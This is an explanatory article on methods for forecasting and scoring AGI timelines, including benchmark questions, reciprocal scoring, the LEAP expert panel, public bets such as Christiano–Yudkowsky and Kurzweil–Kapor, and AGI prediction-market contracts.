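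Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper became disputed because of its wording. After AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, she announced that AI progress had overtaken her forecast. Others replied that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but had asked for a paper "from scratch". She could have prevented the argument by saying in January whether a human could help with the writing.

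### What a correct benchmark forecast says about AGI

Benchmark questions are popular in tournaments for good reasons. They have numerical answers, they settle within months, and they exposed errors in the XPT that its participants would otherwise not have discovered until at least 2030. Accuracy on them does not by itself justify trusting the same forecasters about AGI. The AI Futures Project observes that the 2025 respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively indicate" that AI is on track to reach that level in 2030.

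The word "naively" is needed because respondents with later timelines predicted the benchmarks just as well. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario and had a median of about 2031 for AGI, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI. If two people with these views both predict 40% on FrontierMath, a score of 40.7% supports their timelines equally.

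AI scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, where 1 matches human experts, so it beat them on average on the five of the seven problems it attempted. But the problems are tidy and give quick feedback, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do real AI research on its own, which can involve millions of lines of code and several projects at once.

The XPT's superforecasters evidently saw a similar gap. They gave a 50% chance that by 2060 a single AI system would pass four tests, including programming problems and a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI. But in a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as much as that would, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Hadshar warns that their views look inconsistent, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, many of them clearly did not think that an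 AI that passed the tests would be AGI.

Making a question easy to check can also make it easier for AI. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI. Developers can train a model on mathematics problems by automatically rewarding correct answers, but they have no answer key for a task like planning a wedding. A tournament that uses only benchmarks will therefore tend to make AI look closer to general competence than it is. Including some messy tasks and paying people to judge them would help correct this, though it costs more and will cause some disputes.

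Organizers can also choose questions by how much the answers would change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions of this kind about AI risk. The same idea works for timelines if each forecaster gives three numbers in advance: the chance of the milestone, and the chance of AGI by 2035 with and without it. Here is how someone who currently gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 might answer:

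| Milestone by the end of 2028 | Chance it happens | AGI by 2035 if it does | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 95% on a mathematics benchmark | 50% | 31% | 29% |
| AI plans ten large weddings without human help | 33% | 50% | 20% |

The benchmark question would be easier to settle, but this forecaster has said beforehand that it hardly matters to her. She puts much more weight on whether AI plans the weddings, and has committed to cutting her forecast to 20% if it hasn't done so by the end of 2028. Anyone can then ask her whether she did.

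## How can forecasters be scored when the event is disputed or decades away?

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and the outcome of an AGI forecast may not be known for decades. Even then, people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Organizers can handle the disagreement by holding a vote at the deadline and using the result as the answer, which is a form of intersubjective resolution. To avoid both the disagreement and the wait, they can score each forecast now by comparing it with what other forecasters say.

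The simplest comparison is with the crowd's average. If the crowd gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040 and a forecaster says 30%, her score is the squared difference, 0.01. This works better than one might expect for a method that seems to reward conformity. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 ways of spotting good forecasters, and rank measures of this kind roughly second, behind past accuracy but ahead of intelligence tests and professional credentials. However, much of their evidence comes from questions that closed within months, and crowds may be far less accurate about AGI.

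### Predicting another group's forecast

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose that organizers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median.

Forecasters who are scored on predicting another group's answer can do well by being honest, because careful people who study the same evidence should reach similar answers. If a forecaster concludes that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, 30% is also her best guess of what the other group will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without being able to communicate, because they expect others to choose it too.

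Forecasters can also agree on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Nobody gains by being the only one to switch, so all three outcomes are stable. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, they have to do it too to win the prize.

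A shared starting point causes a subtler problem. Take the earlier forecaster, whose own evidence points to 2030 and whose honest date for AGI is 2035, halfway between that and the consensus of 2040. She expects the other group's private evidence to center on 2035. Its members will combine that evidence with the consensus and say mid-2037 on average, so she should say mid-2037 too. But they are also trying to predict her group, so they move closer to 2040, and she has to follow. If everyone cares only about the prize, they all end up saying 2040, and the organizer learns nothing new.

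Waggoner and Chen, whom Karger and colleagues cite, showed that rewarding people for agreeing reveals only what is common knowledge. Karger and colleagues' own model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared view of the answer. That assumption is hard to believe for AGI, since anyone can look up the Metaculus forecast. Forecasters who also care about being right would not copy the consensus completely.

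Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. A forecaster who has read the article can therefore assume that the other team knows about it. To discourage laziness and cheating, organizers can require written reasons, keep team membership secret and compare forecasts with those of several teams, so that two friends can't easily agree on an answer.

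Reciprocal scoring doesn't help if both groups make the same mistake. In the XPT, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. If organizers had split them into two groups and used this method, a member who privately believed the chance was 60% would have done best by saying about 2%. AI then won gold, but her honest 60% would still have scored poorly.

### Does it work when the answer is known?

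Karger and colleagues tested their method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten things about June 30, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The prizes went to the people closest to the truth in one group, to those closest to a panel of superforecasters in another, and to people chosen at random in the third.

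| Group | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for matching the truth | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The errors are standardized so that the lottery group's mean is zero. People rewarded for matching the superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the truth, and clearly more accurate than those in the lottery. On another measure that used each person's full range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching the truth.

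This is good evidence that people will work hard to predict a respected panel. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters weren't trying to predict the participants in return, as the survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out. The superforecasters were rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes, which kept their answers honest. Two groups predicting each other's views on AGI would have no such reward. The questions also resolved in less than four weeks, so the panel was likely to be roughly right.

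In a second study, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters predicted how government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The study shows that reciprocal scoring is practical, but it can't show that the forecasts were accurate, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

### Truth serums and peer prediction

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. People score higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and if their own predictions are accurate.

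This scoring method rewards answers that prove more common than the panel predicted. It relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a panel has to say whether AGI exists. Believers expect 40% of the panel to say yes, while sceptics expect only 20%. A believer should then expect the panel's average prediction to be 28%, so she thinks "yes" will be more common than predicted. A sceptic should expect an average prediction of 24%, so he thinks "no" will be more common than predicted. Each therefore expects to score best by answering honestly.

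According to Karger and colleagues, Frank and others found that this method made people more honest in online surveys. But the method rewards sincere opinions whether or not they are correct. A faction could also cheat by agreeing to answer "yes" while predicting that few others will.

In peer prediction, participants only give an answer, which the organizer uses to predict someone else's. Suppose two testers separately judge whether an AI can do an accountant's job. The organizer knows from similar tests that one tester says yes 80% of the time when the other says yes, and 30% of the time when the other says no. If a tester says yes, the organizer records an 80% forecast that her colleague will too, and pays her more the lower the forecast's Brier score is. A tester who thinks the AI passed can expect a score of 0.16 if she says so and 0.41 if she lies.

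However, if both testers agree beforehand to say yes whatever they see, each gets 0.04, much more than they would get by answering honestly. The organizer also needs to know how often testers agree. The organizer can learn this for routine product tests but not for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

### A monthly panel of AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one of the first three surveys. They included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

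About once a month, panelists answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for good explanations and for accuracy, which is measured with proper scoring rules. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Because the same people answer every month, the institute can see who changes their mind and compare panelists' short-term accuracy with their long-term views.

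The institute prefers to settle questions with published data. When there is none, it plans to ask panelists for their best estimate at the deadline, or to use a method such as reciprocal scoring. For some broad questions about AI progress, a panel vote will determine the answer.

The panel's makeup therefore matters. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Another 8% worked at top AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found little change in the forecasts. But the mix of voters could still affect a close vote in 2030, as could panelists who vote to make their own forecasts look good.

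### When will most of the panel say that AGI exists?

Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the likely year if they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

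- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile in 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100, as did superforecasters. If a majority does agree by then, the median forecast for the year it happens was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

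It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is the median only if the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough arrival distribution for the experts:

| By | If a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians that may come from different people.

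The forecast also combines the date of AGI with the date when panelists will recognize it. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most of the panel will say no until 2040 should answer 2040. Sceptics could keep saying no for a long time, because the definition covers "every" non-physical occupation and one unusual job could justify a no. A footnote in the institute's summary makes the standard less clear by describing AGI as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. A system that outperformed 95% of lawyers but not the best ones might meet the full definition and fail the footnote's.

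A vote does have an advantage over strict criteria, which can miss the point of a question. In Wave 9, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Voters might well have counted it anyway, but with a vote, forecasters would have had to guess how generous the voters would be.

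### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human minds, write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new ways to solve difficult problems. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match when the institute polls them in December 2030.

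The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". But the first version of the report said the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would best match that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, who had already criticized the choice of scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed that this treated a share of votes as a probability. Bouchard compared it to reading a prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that he will win.

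A blogger called titotal then worked out how much difference this could make. Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores it:

- **Squared error.** She should give the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities: 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.
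- **Absolute error.** She should give the median, which is 20%, because there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%.

The institute scores questions of this kind by squared error, so she should write 36%, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%. Under the same assumptions, someone who wrote 23% would believe that chance was only about 4%. Someone who expected panelists to choose among the three scenarios at random would write 33%, whatever she thought about AI.

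Most panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question and giving their own probability of rapid progress. Others probably did the same, but nobody knows how many, so no formula can recover what the panel believed.

Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended asking panelists to predict how the panel will vote on which scenario came true. People may still disagree about that in 2030, but the institute can score forecasts against a vote. He also imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes gets a more useful answer, which the institute can reward for accuracy. This is a good reason to include the question, but titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel.

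The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger also objected that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that one flawed question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest, but noted that few of the others were about AI progress in general.

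titotal's suggested remedy was to ask panelists directly for their own probability, and then ask how they expect the panel to vote. Wave 8's AGI question avoids the worst of the problem because it asks for the probability of a majority, but it still doesn't ask what panelists themselves believe. If a panelist gives AGI a 23% chance of existing by some date and thinks the majority has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, she should give a 28% chance that the majority will say it exists.

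### What early results can show

Like the XPT, LEAP also asks about things that will happen soon. In Wave 8, panelists predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The evaluation group METR calls this a model's time horizon. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the three groups' medians were close together:

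| Group | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and covered about 84% of the increase that experts had expected over eight months. Panelists who answered in the survey's last few days could have seen the result, which may have raised some forecasts.

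The result suggests that the panel was too cautious about the next few months, but it can't show whether experts or superforecasters are better at forecasting AGI, because the two groups made almost the same prediction for 2026. The eight-hour question should distinguish them sooner. The experts' medians imply that the time horizon would double about every seven months during 2026, but then take more than three years to double again. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time of about 20 months after 2026. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, both groups will have overestimated the slowdown, the experts by more.

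Even that wouldn't settle when AGI will arrive, because people can agree on time horizons, as they do on benchmarks, and still disagree by decades about AGI. Superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour programming tasks by 2028 but expected AGI in 2047, so they evidently think AI could do a day's programming long before it could outperform strong workers in every office job. To test that view, the institute would need to ask about the remaining obstacles, such as whether AI can run a months-long project or learn an unfamiliar job.

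Early results are more useful for scoring forecasters when their forecasts differed widely. In 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. Six of these problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, were unsolved at the time. The median expert forecast was 60%, but a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If the question resolves as yes, a forecast of 81% will get a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30% will get 0.49.

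That large difference should make people trust the optimists more about AI and mathematics. It is weaker evidence about AGI, since computers can check a proof far more easily than a business plan. The proof alone also doesn't officially resolve the LEAP question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has to report a solution, and five mathematicians have to judge how much the AI contributed.

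Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year. This is another reason for caution about using reciprocal scoring for AI timelines, because if leading forecasters share a tendency to underestimate AI, rewarding them for predicting each other's forecasts will preserve it.

### Asking "what if?"

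In Wave 9, panelists answered conditional questions linking the speed of AI progress to its risks. They estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

Answers like these can show whether experts later change their forecasts as they said they would, but not whether those forecasts are right. Only the forecasts for the scenario that happens can be scored, and if progress is moderate, neither set can be. Some conditions are also far more useful than others. Judging by superforecasters' answers, the AI risk questions that McCaslin and colleagues developed were on average nine times as informative as comparable questions from forecasting websites.

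Conditional forecasts don't necessarily show cause and effect either. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during a pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure that masks save lives. Similarly, experts may think rapid AI progress is most likely if companies are racing and regulation is weak. Some of the extra risk they forecast under rapid progress could then come from those conditions, and slowing progress without addressing them might reduce the risk by less than the forecasts suggest.

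Karger and colleagues would ask about causes by having forecasters imagine that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. Nobody can observe that outcome in the real world. But Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Good results would show that an AI forecaster can tell causes from coincidences, but not that it understands what drives AI progress.

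## Do bets and prediction markets make people commit?

LEAP's panelists can win prizes for accuracy, but they can't lose their own money. In a bet, each side has something to lose, so neither will agree until they have settled what counts as winning. For AI timelines, settling the terms may matter more than the money, because people who have been arguing about "AGI" have to find an event that both would recognize.

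### An Olympiad medal in place of an argument

Christiano and Yudkowsky had long disagreed about whether AI would transform the world gradually, with years of fast economic growth first, or suddenly. In late 2021 they looked for a specific prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ends, which he thought was more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

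Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked "epistemic credit" rather than money. Using 8% and 16%, someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. If none did, they should trust Christiano only about a tenth more than Yudkowsky, because Christiano gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%.

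In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Traders on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had disagreed in the comments about whether an AI had to compete at the time or only show that it could have won. The market resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

The result did little to settle the original argument. Both men had expected AI to miss gold, and it would take about seven independent wins of this size to move a listener from trusting them equally to favoring Yudkowsky 99 to 1. One commenter thought that even doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky was far too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed, and added that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had invested little in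 automated theorem proving, so a surprise there was weak evidence about whether progress would be gradual in areas where they spend heavily.

Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five solved problems were unusually easy for an Olympiad, while the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. AI failed to do so in 2025 and succeeded in 2026, a year too late to count.

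Still, Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would lead him to raise the probability he gave to transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and to a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Listeners learn more from this than from the result of the bet.

### Definitions that both sides could sign

In April 2022, a forum post gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would be reached by a deadline. The milestones included an Olympiad gold medal, a 90% score on a mathematics benchmark, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away without breaking any.

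Two people accepted the bet. Its longer version required them to be 75% sure of two milestones, and critics complained that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no reason to be that confident. One critic also objected that an AI might become dictator of every country while still unable to wash dishes.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett wrote that the bet had been a bad one even for people who expected AGI to take a long time. But he had said he saw a "huge gap" between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, so losing the bet didn't commit him to a particular date for AGI. Losing the bet did lead him to review his mistakes in public, milestone by milestone.

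The oldest of these wagers dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each spend two hours chatting online with the computer and with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must match or beat that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil and Kapor each choose one member of the committee that runs the test, and those two choose a third.

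These rules have already prevented one false alarm. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test, but Kurzweil did not claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning.

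*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks are at the limit of human ability, such as writing Pulitzer-caliber books, so he needs at least two of those four even if AI does everything else. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis gives Brundage a good case for "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries". The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, and whether Alpöge's guidance was more than the "little or no human involvement" that the task allows.

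Economic growth offers a cleaner test. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person will have risen by at least 15% within a year. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), specify the official data series. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count, and they include only humans in the population. The two sides haven't yet named an arbiter for disputes.

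The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, took nearly the opposite approach. They bet on whether world output will quadruple or halve by the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that output means what the world "conceptually" produces, including things that official statistics miss, such as goods that AIs make in space. Someone has to judge how much that is, and Karnofsky agreed to let Caplan do it.

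| Bet (side expecting the event first) | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil v. Kapor | End of 2029 | $20,000 in total | 50% | Open |
| Two takers v. Barnett and Besiroglu | End of 2025 or 2029 | Even, or 3 to 1 | 50% or 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| Brundage v. Marcus | End of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | End of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 17% | Open |
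| MacAskill's side v. Moll's side | End of 2033 | $60,000 v. $240,000 | 20% | Open |

A bettor breaks even, on average, if his chance of winning equals his share of the total stakes. Brundage should therefore want this bet only if he is more than 91% sure of winning. Marcus should want it unless he also thinks Brundage is at least 91% likely to win, so readers can learn almost nothing from the odds about what Marcus believes. They may not learn much about Brundage's beliefs either, because both men promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

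### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't collect her winnings if she is right. In 2012, the economist Garett Jones proposed paying the pessimist first, as *Betting on bad futures* describes. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan writes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still running around on its surface.

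At first glance, the terms imply a 50% chance of doom, because Yudkowsky gets $100 for sure and has a 50% chance of repaying $200. But he also has the use of the money for 13 years. If r is the interest rate after inflation and p is the probability that the world ends, he breaks even when:

> 100 = 200 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)¹³

When the interest rate r is 2%, the break-even probability p is 35%. When r is 4%, p is 17%. At about 5.5%, p falls to zero, because $100 in a savings account would double by 2030 and Yudkowsky should take the money whatever he thinks about AI. Caplan therefore calls the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. Default risk also lowers p. At 2% interest, a 10% chance that Yudkowsky will be alive but unable to pay reduces it from 35% to 28%.

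Even these figures assume that Yudkowsky can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere. He wouldn't have to repay a bank after the end of the world either, and at 2% interest he would owe the bank only $129 if the world survived. A pessimist with good credit would therefore do better to borrow from a bank than to bet with Caplan. Yudkowsky probably didn't intend the bet to show how likely he thought doom was anyway. He had Caplan announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

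Nobody else accepted these terms until 2026, when Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, took $250 and agreed to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Caplan (2026) notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he will now double his money in under four years, a return of at least about 19% a year. In the comments on an earlier wager, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn had said he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%. At that rate, his break-even probability of the world ending by then is around 30%, depending on inflation. This is better evidence of real pessimism than Yudkowsky's bet, although Colbourn may also value the publicity.

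### What the markets ask

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 32 cents suggests that traders give the event roughly a 32% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus isn't a market, since its forecasters don't trade.

Manifold and Metaculus define AGI very differently in their questions. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* describes it as AI that can "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", and resolves yes if "such a system is created and publicly announced" before 2027. Metaculus requires "a single unified software system" that passes a list of tests, one of which is a two-hour conversation that can include images and audio.

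The real-money contracts depend on what companies announce. One Kalshi contract pays out "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI", according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. Another, described in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, covers all companies and has a stricter rule. A company must state explicitly that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "AGI-level" don't count. A Polymarket contract requires OpenAI or its representative to announce "that it has created an artificial general intelligence (AGI)", according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. The main source for settling that contract is OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used".

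| Question | Forecast | Recorded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 25% by September 2026, 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 | July |
| Metaculus, general AI | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | July |
| Manifold, AGI exists | 32% before 2028, 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035 | June |
| Kalshi, any company announces AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 | June |
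| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 | April |
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces AGI | 12% before 2027 | June |

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists a 55% chance on Manifold that AGI will exist before 2030. Kalshi's traders gave a 71% chance that some company will announce AGI by then. The two markets have different traders, but the gap makes sense if many of them expect a company to announce AGI before it exists.

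Forecasts for a fixed definition also move, as Metaculus' did in 2022. Metaculus' median date for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 in July 2026. The median for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 2027 in October 2025 and had moved only a month by July 2026.

### Did the "AGI era" settle anything?

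The Polymarket contract was still open when Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026. Traders who had bet yes could point to his "I think we're there" and note that OpenAI's president is clearly an official representative. Those who had bet no could reply that he had avoided a formal declaration. No settlement seems to have been reported by early December.

ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* grades the contract's rules a C because they name several sources without saying which prevails if the sources disagree. Polymarket settles such contracts through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer with a deposit, and if another person challenges it, holders of UMA's digital tokens can vote. Kalshi's stricter wording favors a "no" resolution, since the phrase "AGI era" doesn't explicitly state that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

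Contracts on whether OpenAI will announce AGI are easier to settle than a question about AGI itself, but traders are mostly predicting what the company will say. OpenAI could make "yes" correct by calling a modest model AGI, or make "no" correct by building AGI without announcing it.

Manifold's looser questions cause a different kind of argument, about changing the rules after people have bet. In November 2025, when people had already bet on the "before 2027" market, a moderator tied it to another market on the year AGI arrives. The first market will resolve as no if the second does so for 2026 and every earlier year, but if the second resolves as yes for any of those years, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty". On Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, someone proposed using a Turing test, and a trader objected that they had staked play money precisely because the market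 didn't use one.

Clear rules have problems too. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because Metaculus' criteria require a single system that can also play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game. This could be a good bet even for someone who thought AI would soon be able to do most office work. Another trader refused to bet because the answer depended on whether "industry experts" agreed, and the trader considered them biased.

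### Why a nine-year contract is a poor guide

Suppose a trader is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within nine years, and a contract will pay her $1 at the end if she is right. On average she can expect 90 cents, but she has to wait nine years for it. If safe savings earn 4% a year, she should pay no more than 63 cents:

> 0.90 ÷ 1.04⁹ = 0.63

Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think she is far less confident than she is. She also won't bet against AGI unless a "no" contract costs 7 cents or less, which would put "yes" at 93 cents or more. When "yes" costs between 63 and 93 cents, she does better to leave her money in the bank.

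For two people to bet against each other, their stakes must add up to the dollar the winner receives. If they could earn 4% a year elsewhere during the nine years before the bet settles, both will stake enough only if their probabilities differ by at least 42 percentage points. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance and someone who gives it 45% disagree a lot, but no bet between them would be worthwhile for both. People who expect AGI to kill them, or to make everyone rich, have even less reason to wait for the payout.

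An exchange can largely solve this by investing traders' money and paying them the interest. If it paid the full 4%, the trader would pay 90 cents for her contract. MacAskill and Moll solved it by leaving out escrow, so everyone keeps their stakes until the bet ends. But MacAskill's partners have to trust Ho to pay them $200,000, plus inflation, as late as 2034.

Shorter contracts also help. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace their long bet with a series of two-year contracts, and Manifold considered a market on the price its Olympiad market would have a few weeks later. Traders in such a market get their money back sooner, but they are predicting other traders' opinions, which has the same problems as reciprocal scoring.

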